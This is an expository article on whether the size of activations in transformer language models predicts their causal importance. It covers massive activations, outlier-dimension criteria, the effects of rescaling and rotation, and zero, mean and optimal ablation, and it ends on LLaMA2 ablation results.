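# Does the size of an internal activation predict its causal importance in language models?

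## Hidden states, large activations and causal importance

A language model predicts the next word by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in a stack of layers. In most models that researchers have examined, a handful of activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Their size alone does not show whether they matter most to what the model does. To find out, researchers have to change these activations and see what happens to the output.

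### From tokens to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of $d$ numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta used in much of the research on large activations, $d$ is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, 32 in LLaMA2-7B, and each layer produces an updated vector of $d$ numbers for every token. A hidden state is one token's vector between two layers. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe a token's successive hidden states as a "residual stream" that each part of the model reads from and adds its output to.

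A layer has two such parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token by itself. Both follow the same routine, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write for Llama-style models as

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state that enters block $i$, and $F_i$ is the block's own computation. The block takes a copy of the hidden state, normalizes the copy, computes on it, and adds the result to the original. RMSNorm, the normalizing step, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

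$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

Real models also multiply each dimension by a learned constant, and some, such as GPT-2, use a variant called LayerNorm that subtracts the mean first. After the last block, the model normalizes once more, multiplies the result by a final matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

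An activation is one entry in one hidden state, identified by its layer, token position and dimension. For a ten-token text, LLaMA2-7B produces 40,960 activations after each layer.

Blocks only add to the hidden state, so a large value from an early block stays there until a later block adds its opposite. Blocks also read only the normalized copy, so they never receive the raw values. Suppose one activation at some token is 2,600 and the other 4,095 are around 0.2. The root-mean-square size is about 2,600 divided by the square root of 4,096, or roughly 41. In the normalized copy, the large value becomes just under 64 and the others about 0.005, with the ratio between them unchanged.

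### How uneven the sizes are

Those figures are close to real ones. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ranks about 40,000 activations by magnitude, all from one layer of LLaMA2-7B on a short text. The last column below shows each magnitude divided by the median.

| Position in the ranking | Magnitude | Approximate multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
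| Largest | 2,622.0 | 13,000 |
| 2nd | 1,547.0 | 7,700 |
| 3rd | 802.0 | 4,000 |
| 4th | 477.3 | 2,400 |
| 5th | 156.9 | 780 |
| 10th | 45.7 | 230 |
| 100th | 10.6 | 53 |
| Top 1% | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Top 10% | 0.6 | 3 |
| Median | 0.2 | 1 |

The tenth-largest value is less than a fiftieth of the largest. In this model, the top values consistently occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first period or line break. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

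### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Two different things go by the name of "outliers" in this literature, and results about one often get quoted as results about the other.

An outlier dimension has unusually large values for many or most tokens. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues described these dimensions in *LLM.int8()* (2022) while looking for a way to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 outlying values across all layers for each 2,048-token text, all in the same six dimensions. These values appeared at about three quarters of token positions. They were fairly modest in size, up to about 20 times as large as values in other dimensions.

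A massive activation is a single value, at one token and one dimension, whose size is above 100 and at least about a thousand times the median. The four largest values in the table qualify. *IntactKV* (2024) reports that such outliers, found at a text's opening tokens, are up to hundreds of times larger than the outliers that persist across all tokens.

Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions. Using the definition from the 8-bit work, they found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none held a massive activation. The definition partly explains this result, because it requires large values at a fair share of tokens, so one or two massive values can't qualify a dimension by themselves. But overlap was still possible, since a dimension could have been moderately large everywhere and massive at the first token. The evidence covers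 only two models from one family, so the result may not hold generally.

The measurements also come from different places in the network. Dettmers and colleagues measured the normalized copy of the hidden state that enters the attention and feed-forward computations, whereas massive activations occur in the hidden state itself. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found that outlier dimensions first arise after the normalization step in the first layer, and traced the increase to the learned constants that rescale each dimension. A size of 6 in one study and a size of 100 in another may therefore refer to different quantities.

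Inconsistent terminology makes this worse. Raman and colleagues call outlier dimensions "channel-wise outliers", while *DuQuant* (2024) distinguishes "normal outliers" from "massive outliers", which it locates at the input to the second matrix of the feed-forward block, inside a layer. *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) uses the same two terms for diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly refining a whole passage, and reports that massive outliers there spread over more tokens than usual. The number of affected tokens therefore varies, but it is small in ordinary models. *SignRot* (2026) counts at most about three per text in most of the models it covers.

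In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) counted a dimension as an outlier if it had extreme values on at least half of 50,000 text fragments. They found between 4 and 36 outlier dimensions in the final layer of each of eight models. Most were not outliers in earlier layers, and the final layers contained no massive activations.

### What it means for an activation to matter

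The causal importance of an activation is how much the model's output or performance changes when someone changes the activation and lets the rest of the computation run on. Write $L$ for the model's average error on some set of texts, and $L(do(a \leftarrow v))$ for its error when activation $a$ takes the value $v$ whatever the earlier layers computed. Then

$$\text{importance of } a = L(do(a \leftarrow v)) - L$$

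The $do$ marks an intervention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes ablation, the removal of a value, in this way, with $v$ set to zero for zero ablation and to an average value for mean ablation. An activation's importance is therefore always relative to the value that replaces it, and a different replacement can change the result completely.

The notation goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sets out a hierarchy of causal questions. Questions about association (what does seeing $X$ tell us about $Y$?) are at the bottom. Questions about intervention (what happens to $Y$ if we set $X$?) are above them, and evidence about association alone cannot answer them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the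 same division to language models. Observing activations supports claims of association, while ablating them supports claims about how an edit changes behavior on average over a set of prompts. A list of activation sizes involves no intervention, so it supports only claims of association, however extreme the sizes.

Correlation can understate the causal importance of massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, or between 5% and 6% of the mean. A value that barely changes from text to text can barely correlate with anything that does change. The model might be unable to function without this activation, yet a researcher looking for correlations with the model's output would find almost none.

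A model may not use information that its activations represent clearly. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) examines how models represent the size of numbers they read. The late layers arranged numbers in an orderly geometry, but the model did not use it to compare two numbers. The geometry at layer 5 was less orderly, yet shifting activations along the direction for number size changed the answer's probability by 0.028, about four times the effect of a shift in a random direction.

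*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses the phrase "causal importance" for parameters rather than activations. It gives pieces of a model's weights a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the output should stay nearly the same whether the piece is present, absent or partly removed. As with activations, the underlying test is to remove something and compare the outputs.

### Perplexity and zero-shot accuracy

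Most studies measure the damage from an ablation with perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gave the tokens that actually occurred the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

$$PP = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that assigned equal probability to $k$ tokens at every step would score exactly $k$. The intact LLaMA2-7B scores 5.47 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Dettmers and colleagues chose perplexity because it is sensitive to even slight damage from low-precision arithmetic. It has no upper limit, though, so once a model has collapsed, the difference between a perplexity of ten thousand and one of a million means little. The perplexities of two models are directly comparable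 only if both models split text into the same tokens.

Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test questions a model answers correctly without worked examples in the prompt. Sun and colleagues average it over five tests of reading, common sense and school science, on which the intact LLaMA2-7B scores 68.95%. Three of the tests offer two answers per question and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40%, and a model that falls to that level has lost all the ability these tests measure.

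Both yardsticks average over many texts. An activation that matters a great deal on one input in a thousand will look unimportant on either.

### Who treats size as importance

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, have far more activations than they can examine, and size is an easy way to choose among them. This does no harm if they treat the result as a shortlist. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested features of GPT-2 (directions in the hidden state extracted by a separate network) whose activations differed by 28 to 48 units depending on which name the sentence called for. Removing one such feature weakened the model's preference for the right name, but removing fifteen at once still left the model correct on 98% of prompts.

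Pruning compresses a model by deleting parts with low importance scores, and some of those scores are based on activation size. The importance of a single neuron is hard to measure even directly. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.059 between importance rankings of single feed-forward neurons from two halves of the same data. The correlation reached 0.781 only for groups of about 100 neurons. These are ordinary neurons with tiny effects, so the finding may not apply to massive activations, but it means that a ranking of ordinary activations by importance may be mostly noise.

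Large activations cause problems for quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision, whether or not they are causally important. If the 40,000 activations from the table are stored as 8-bit integers with a single scale, the grid has 127 steps on each side of zero. A maximum of 2,622 makes each step about 20.6 wide, so every value smaller than 10.3 in magnitude rounds to zero, and only about a hundred values survive. Practical systems use finer scales but face the same problem, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) calls massive activations the principal obstacle to low-precision training and inference. *LLM.int8()* handles outlier dimensions by keeping any dimension that contains a value of 6 or more in 16-bit precision, about 0.1% of dimensions, and running the rest in 8-bit. This preserves the large values, but it also lets the remaining values use a finer scale, so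 the method's success is weak evidence that the large values themselves matter.

### Three questions about size

"Does size predict importance?" runs together three questions that call for different experiments:

1. Within one model, do outliers matter more than ordinary activations?
2. Among the outliers, do the larger ones matter more than the smaller ones?
3. Does a model with larger outliers depend on them more than a model with smaller ones does?

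Size can predict causal importance in one sense but not in another. For example, all four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B might matter more than any of the other 40,000 values, while the one with magnitude 477 matters as much as the one with magnitude 2,622. Size would then separate massive activations from ordinary ones but would not predict importance among the massive ones. An experiment that removes all four together, and compares the damage with the removal of four ordinary values, cannot show whether size predicts importance among the four.

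Comparisons between models are the most likely to mislead, because activation sizes vary so widely. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found maxima between roughly 100 and 1,000 in the Qwen3.5 family and close to 700,000 in Gemma3-27B. This difference alone doesn't show that Gemma depends on its outliers a thousand times more, because a model's hidden states can be rescaled with almost no effect on its output. If we take any model that follows the routine above and multiply its table of token vectors and the final matrix of every attention and feed-forward block by ten, every hidden state becomes ten times larger. The normalization before each block and before the final prediction divides the ten out again, so the output stays the same apart from a negligible rounding term, and the model depends on its outliers no more than before.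 Real models differ in more than scale, so experiments could still test whether some depend more on their outliers, but they would have to define what counts as large in each model before comparing them.

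## Measuring size in absolute and relative terms

Researchers have no agreed definition of a large activation. Some set an absolute threshold, others compare an activation with those around it, and the best-known rule for massive activations does both. The definition determines which activations an experiment removes, so two studies of "outliers" can test different activations.

### The criteria in use

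For Dettmers and colleagues, dimension $j$ is an outlier dimension if

$$|x_{l,t,j}| \geq 6.0 \quad \text{in at least 25\% of layers } l \text{ and 6\% of token positions } t$$

They chose the three numbers by trial. They set the threshold at 6.0 because quantization stopped harming perplexity once they treated every value of magnitude 6 or more as an outlier. They then chose the two percentages so that exactly one dimension would qualify in their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. The exact threshold hardly matters, because outlier dimensions hold far larger values than ordinary ones. *llm int8 and emergent features* (Dettmers, 2022) gives typical values at different tokens of −60, −45, −51, −35, −20 and −67 for an outlier dimension, and −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08 for an ordinary one.

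*Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the same rule to a set of other models with about six billion parameters and found no outlier dimensions in any of them. It then followed the original procedure for setting the threshold, lowering it until exactly one dimension qualified in its smallest model. At the resulting threshold of 4.2, most of the larger models still had no outlier dimensions.

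The rule for massive activations, from Sun and colleagues, applies to a single value $a$:

$$|a| > 100 \quad \text{and} \quad |a| \gtrsim 1000 \times \mathrm{median}(|h|)$$

Here $h$ covers the values of all tokens at that layer. The second condition requires a magnitude "at least or around" 1,000 times the median, which leaves borderline cases. The fifth-largest value in their LLaMA2-7B example is 156.9, and they report the median as 0.2, so with rounding the ratio could be from about 630 to 1,050. They don't count this value as massive, but someone else using the same rule might.

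Another approach counts standard deviations. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and marked values for which

$$|a - \mu| > 6\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all values at the same point in the network. Raman and colleagues apply the idea to whole dimensions. The average of the dimension must exceed the overall average by a chosen number of standard deviations, and the values within the dimension must also stay close together. The second requirement rules out a dimension that is huge at one token and ordinary everywhere else, so this rule excludes massive activations by design.

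Macocco and colleagues use ranks. They pool the magnitudes of all dimensions in a layer over all 50,000 texts, call the top 1% extreme, and count dimension $j$ as an outlier if its median value over the texts is extreme:

$$|\mathrm{median}_i(h_{i,j})| \geq q_{99}$$

where $i$ runs over the texts and $q_{99}$ is the magnitude that only 1% of the values exceed. By this standard every layer has extreme values, however even its distribution. The rule also limits how many outlier dimensions there can be. Each one uses up extreme values on at least half of the texts, so at most 2% of dimensions can qualify. That is 102 of the 5,120 dimensions in Pythia-12B, where Macocco and colleagues found 36. Because a rank says nothing about distance, they also checked how far the outlier dimensions stood out. On average these were at least eight standard deviations above the mean in every model, and 29 in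 OPT-13B, which had only four of them.

Some thresholds are much stricter than others. The table below applies each one to the 40,000 activations in the LLaMA2-7B layer described earlier. It leaves out the requirement that outlier dimensions be large at many tokens, and it applies the 6.0 threshold to raw hidden states, although Dettmers and colleagues did not use it there.

| Threshold | Magnitude needed in this layer | Activations that pass |
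|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of magnitudes | 1.1 | 400 |
| Magnitude of at least 6.0 | 6.0 | Between 100 and 400 |
| Six standard deviations from the mean | About 96 | 5 |
| Above 100 and 1,000 times the median | 200 | 4 |

Even under a single rule, the number of coordinates that count as massive depends on the threshold. In a Llama-style model with 1.28 billion parameters, *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) counted 15 massive coordinates at a threshold of 2, the loosest it used, and only 4 at a threshold of 20, the strictest.

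Measuring size in standard deviations has a particular weakness here because extreme values inflate the standard deviation itself. Nearly all of the standard deviation in the LLaMA2-7B layer, about 16, comes from the four largest values. Without those four, it would be between 1 and 3, and the six-sigma threshold would drop from 96 to between 6 and 18. The tenth-largest value, 45.7, would then become an outlier even though it hasn't changed. Also, none of $d$ numbers can lie more than $\sqrt{d-1}$ standard deviations from their mean, a limit of about 64 for one token in LLaMA2-7B. If the other activations are near 0.2, an activation of 2,600 scores just under 64, and so does an activation of 260.

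### "6.0" is not "six standard deviations"

Dettmers and colleagues base their rule on a raw magnitude of 6.0, and Bondarenko and colleagues base theirs on six standard deviations. The shared number makes the rules easy to confuse, and recent papers still confuse them. For example, the introduction to Chen and colleagues' 2026 survey credits Dettmers and colleagues with a "6σ rule" that does not appear in the Dettmers paper.

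The two rules agree only where the standard deviation is close to 1. This is roughly true of a normalized hidden state, because RMSNorm gives it a root-mean-square size of exactly 1 before the learned constants rescale each dimension. Dettmers and colleagues took most of their measurements at such points, which may explain why the mistake rarely causes visible trouble. It can cause a lot of trouble in raw hidden states. In the LLaMA2-7B layer above, a researcher searching for six-sigma outliers would find five, while one searching for magnitudes above 6.0 would find at least a hundred.

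### Maximum activations in 24 models

Chen and colleagues measured how large activations get in recent open models. For their main analysis, they ran 24 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and reference works. They recorded each checkpoint's largest magnitude across the embeddings, the hidden states, the attention and feed-forward outputs, the gates inside the feed-forward blocks and the final normalization. In 22 of the 24 checkpoints, this maximum was in a hidden state.

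Within a family, larger models usually had larger peaks, but peaks differed much more between families. Architecture also seemed to matter. Qwen3-32B peaked at 35,328, whereas Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar size that uses only some of its parameters for each token, peaked at 1,512. In the Ling-mini series, the peak rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens of training to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

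Adding text can raise a maximum but never lower it, so these figures might have depended on a few unusual inputs. To check, Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement on random subsets of 1,000 and 2,000 texts for four models. The peaks stayed at the same order of magnitude, and their standard deviation across repeats was at most about 10% of their mean.

Twenty of the 24 checkpoints met Sun and colleagues' rule. The table shows seven of the 24, from the lowest peak to the highest. The ratio is the peak divided by the median magnitude in the same token's hidden state.

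| Model | Peak | Median | Ratio | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | No |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,620 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,650 | Yes |
| Gemma2-27B | 157,696 | 122 | 1,290 | Yes |
| Gemma3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | Yes |

Models rank differently by peak activation than by the ratio of peak to median. Gemma2-27B has a peak about 100 times that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but its ratio is only half as large. The two measures differ most clearly in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose peak of 7,968 is three times the largest value in LLaMA2-7B and nearly 80 times the absolute threshold. But the median for the same token is 13.9, so the ratio is only 573 and the model fails the relative threshold. Chen and colleagues describe its activations as large but dense, since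 the token with the peak also has large values in most of its other dimensions.

Even this result depends on the choice of median. Chen and colleagues take the median over only the token with the peak, whereas Sun and colleagues take it over all tokens at the layer. The survey also reports that only the top 10% of magnitudes in Qwen2.5-1.5B exceed 1.37. The peak token's median is 13.9, so this figure can't describe that token alone and presumably covers the whole layer. If so, the layer-wide median is at most 1.37, the ratio of peak to median is at least 5,800, and Qwen2.5-1.5B passes easily.

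### Rescaling changes absolute size and nothing else

As noted earlier, rescaling the hidden states of a model that normalizes before each block (a "pre-norm" model) leaves its output unchanged. This follows from an identity in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)$$

A hidden state with four activations, (1, 3, 3, 9), has a root-mean-square size of 5, so the next block receives (0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 1.8). Multiplying the hidden state by 100 gives (100, 300, 300, 900), with a root-mean-square size of 500, and the next block still receives the same values. The largest activation grows from 9 to 900, but it is three times the median in both versions.

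RMSNorm adds a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Scaling down a model's activations by some factor requires shrinking this constant by the square of that factor.

Shrinking LLaMA2-7B in this way by a factor of 30 reduces its largest activation from 2,622 to 87. This is below the absolute threshold of 100, so the model no longer has any massive activations under Sun and colleagues' rule. Yet its output is the same as the original's for every text. The outputs also match when that activation is set to zero in both versions, because rescaling leaves zero unchanged. The activations at every position therefore have the same causal importance in both versions, although their sizes differ by a factor of 30. Absolute size could still correlate with importance across real models if training happened to produce comparable scales, but the survey's peaks span nearly four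 orders of magnitude, which gives little reason to expect this.

Dettmers and colleagues instead measured the normalized copy, which does not depend on the scale of the hidden state, but its size is still partly arbitrary. If one multiplies RMSNorm's learned constants by ten and divides the matrices applied to the result by ten, the output again stays the same, but a value of 0.8 in the normalized copy becomes 8 and crosses the 6.0 threshold.

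Absolute size does matter for hardware. The 16-bit format float16 cannot hold numbers above about 65,500. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had to run the Gemma-3 models in 32-bit precision because their activations exceeded that limit. The problem comes from the number format, and a rescaled copy of the same model could avoid it.

### Scale-free measures

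He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, argue that a measure of outliers should not depend on activation scale at all. They use two that don't. The max-median ratio divides the largest magnitude at each token by the median magnitude at that token, and then usually averages over tokens. Their version of kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are, starts from the root-mean-square size $s_j$ of each dimension over all tokens:

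$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

It equals 1 when all dimensions are equally large and approaches $d$ when one dimension dominates.

He and colleagues found that kurtosis and the max-median ratio were highly correlated in the models they trained. But the two measures can differ greatly when a model has massive activations. Suppose a text has 4,096 tokens, the model has 4,096 dimensions, and every activation is 0.2 except for one value of 2,600 at the first token. The kurtosis is about 3,400, close to its maximum. The max-median ratio is 13,000 at the first token and 1 at all the others, so its average is about 4, which on its own would suggest that the model has no notable outliers.

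*From Attention to Activation* (2024) computes a more conventional kurtosis separately for each layer and token position, which avoids averaging over tokens. Normally distributed values score about 3 on this measure. Kurtosis has a ceiling, as does size measured in standard deviations, so it is better for detecting that a token has an extreme outlier than for measuring how extreme the outlier is.

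Scale and relative outlier status can also change at different rates within one model. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) tracked both through the layers of a fine-tuned 12-layer model. From the embeddings to layer 11, the average variance rose from 0.25 to 0.58, while kurtosis rose from 9 to 271. Most of the change was in the shape of the distribution, which average sizes don't show.

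The absolute size of the largest activation can fall much more than its relative size. When Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a technique that controls the spread of its weights, the largest activation fell from 1,416 to 235. The median also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2, so the ratio of the largest activation to the median dropped only from about 1,800 to about 1,200. The model still had massive activations by the usual rule.

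### Rotation changes relative size as well

Dividing by the median removes the dependence on scale but not the dependence on coordinates. A hidden state is a vector, and its activations are its coordinates along a set of axes. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates while the vector's length stays the same. RMSNorm divides by a quantity that depends only on length, so normalizing and rotating give the same result in either order. *QuaRot* (2024), a quantization method that relies on this, writes it as

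$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(X) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(XQ^\top)\,Q$$

where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. If someone also rotates every matrix that reads from or writes to the hidden state, the model computes exactly the same output as before. RMSNorm's learned constants would spoil this, since they treat each dimension differently, so engineers first merge them into the neighboring matrices. The rotation must also be the same everywhere. As *ARO* (2026) points out, the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix have to share it.

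A four-dimensional example shows what happens to an outlier. Start with the hidden state (9, 1, 1, 1), and multiply it by

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is (6, 4, 4, 4). Both vectors have a squared length of 84. The largest value was nine times the median and is now only 1.5 times the median. Now suppose the next block has a row of weights (2, 0, 1, 0). Applied to the original hidden state, it gives 2 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 19. The same rotation turns the weights into (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5), and applied to the rotated hidden state they give 9 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 19 again. (The example skips normalization, which would divide both results by the same number.)

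The effect is much stronger in a real model because the value is spread over more dimensions. A value of 2,600 spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions becomes about 41 in each, so no value exceeds 100 or stands out from the median. Methods such as QuaRot and *DFRot* (2024) use rotations to even out values in this way, which makes them easier to store at low precision.

If any set of axes would work equally well, it is odd that trained models have outliers along particular dimensions. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes these outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each parameter and so treats the axes differently from other directions. If so, the outliers align with particular dimensions because of how people train models, and the function that the model computes does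 not require this alignment.

Zeroing a given activation has the same effect after a rescaling as before it, but zeroing one coordinate after a rotation is a different intervention. In the small example, zeroing the largest activation removes 96% of the squared length before the rotation and 43% after it. In the 4,096-dimensional case, zeroing one of the evenly sized values removes about 0.02%. Relative size and importance change together under rotation, so rotation doesn't show that they are unrelated. It shows that whether an activation is an outlier and whether it matters both depend on the coordinates used. Researchers nearly always use the coordinates the model was trained in, but quantized models often come already rotated, and their activation statistics are not comparable with those of the original.

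The ratio between the length of one token's hidden state and the lengths at other tokens stays the same whatever units or axes are used. If most tokens have activations around 0.2 in 4,096 dimensions, their hidden states have a length of about 13. A token with one activation of 2,600 has a hidden state about 200 times as long. This comparison can identify unusual tokens, but not which dimension is responsible.

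### Layer, token position and the BOS token

Even with a fixed criterion and fixed coordinates, the measured size of activations depends on where in the model and in the text they are measured. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations in Qwen3-4B arise at one layer and that later layers carry them forward. Chen and colleagues saw a similar jump followed by a plateau in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but in Qwen3.5 and Gemma, magnitudes built up gradually and often peaked in the later layers. A measurement from a middle layer would therefore capture the full size of the outliers in some families and understate it in others. In the survey, Qwen2.5-32B has a maximum of 22,144 at the layer used to test for massive activations and 30,848 over the whole model.

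Activation sizes also differ between places within a layer. In the eleventh layer of BERT, Bondarenko and colleagues found that the input and output of the feed-forward block had very different ranges, because the strong outliers were in the output. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports outliers in layer outputs from the shallow layers through the middle ones, but outliers in the values entering the last matrix of the feed-forward block in only a few shallow and deep layers.

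Token position often matters more than layer. Sun and colleagues sorted models into three groups by where massive activations occur. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only at the starting token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also occur at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B and several others, they can also occur at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". BERT's outliers follow a related pattern. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) found that more than 97% of the six-sigma outliers in its last layers were at periods, commas or the special token that separates passages.

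A study that samples only certain words may thus miss the outliers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) collected hidden states at chosen words in ordinary sentences and found magnitudes of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, close to the peak in the survey, but only about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The difference probably comes from how the two models begin a text, not from a lack of massive activations in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3 normally places a BOS token before the text, so the first word is never the starting token, while Qwen2.5 does not, so a chosen word can be in the starting position.

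Whether a model has massive activations can depend on the BOS token. Sun and colleagues ran most of their analysis without one, and confirmed for three models that adding it did not make massive activations disappear. Owen and colleagues tested more models with and without it, on the sentence "Summer is warm. Winter is cold". Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only with the BOS token. The Gemma-3 models they tested had them in both conditions, but the magnitudes were much smaller without the token.

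For the Gemma family, results with the BOS token are more informative, because every Gemma model tested predicted text worse without it. When the token is present, setting Gemma-7B's massive activations to zero makes its predictions collapse, but without the token the model has no massive activations to ablate.

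## Choosing what to replace an activation with

An ablation has to write a new value in place of the activation it removes, because the next layer needs a number in every dimension and, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value. In the best-known experiment on massive activations, one replacement destroyed the model's performance and another had almost no effect.

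### Overwriting an activation

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of texts and record its perplexity or accuracy.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a dimension.
3. Run the model again up to that layer, and overwrite the activation there.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual on the altered hidden state.
5. Compare the new perplexity or accuracy with the old one.

In LLaMA2-7B, a single edit to the output of layer 2 removes the massive activations from all later layers, unless a later block produces them again. An edit after layer 20 could make the activations look less important than they are, because layers 3 to 20 would already have used the original values. Sun and colleagues therefore edit the hidden state once, where the massive activations first appear.

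It is also easy to edit the wrong numbers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes this mistake with attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block. Each head produces a short list of numbers, and a matrix then mixes the lists. Code that zeroes some of the numbers after the mixing removes a little of every head instead of all of one. A similar mistake is possible with massive activations, because zeroing a dimension in one block's output removes only what that block adds to the hidden state and leaves what earlier blocks added.

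### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Suppose an activation takes the value $a(x)$ when the model reads text $x$. We can split this value into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

An activation on a text $x$ can be written as $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average over a reference set of texts and $\delta(x)$ is its deviation from that average on $x$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split for attention heads to explain why different ablations measure different things. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

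| Ablation | Value written | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Does the model need the value to be there at all? |
| Mean | $\mu$ | Does the model use the way the value varies between texts? |
| Resample | $a(x')$, from another text $x'$ | What happens if the value belongs to the wrong text? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well can the model do with no information from this value? |

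Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, who define the replacement as

$$a^* = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x;\, a \leftarrow v),\ M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x;\, a \leftarrow v)$ is its prediction with the activation set to $v$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

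By this measure, optimal ablation can never do more damage than the other three methods. Zero and the mean are both constants, and no constant does less damage than $a^*$. Resampling inserts a different value each time, but its average damage is an average over many constants, each of which does at least as much damage as $a^*$.

In all four methods, the replacement carries no information about the text the model is reading. Other methods keep some of that information. One adds random noise to the original value. Another, counterfactual ablation, takes the value from a near-copy of the text in which only the relevant words differ. For example, if the task is to work out which of two people received an apple, the near-copy changes only the names. This tests one piece of information while disturbing little else, but someone has to write a suitable near-copy for every text.

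### Zero and mean ablation in LLaMA2

Sun and colleagues applied zero and mean ablation to the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They edited up to four activations per text after layer 2 in the 7B model and two after layer 4 in the 13B model.

For the mean ablation, they replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 texts from RedPajama, a large collection of training text. They then measured perplexity on WikiText, C4 (web pages) and PG-19 (books), and zero-shot accuracy on the five tests described earlier.

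| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
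| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

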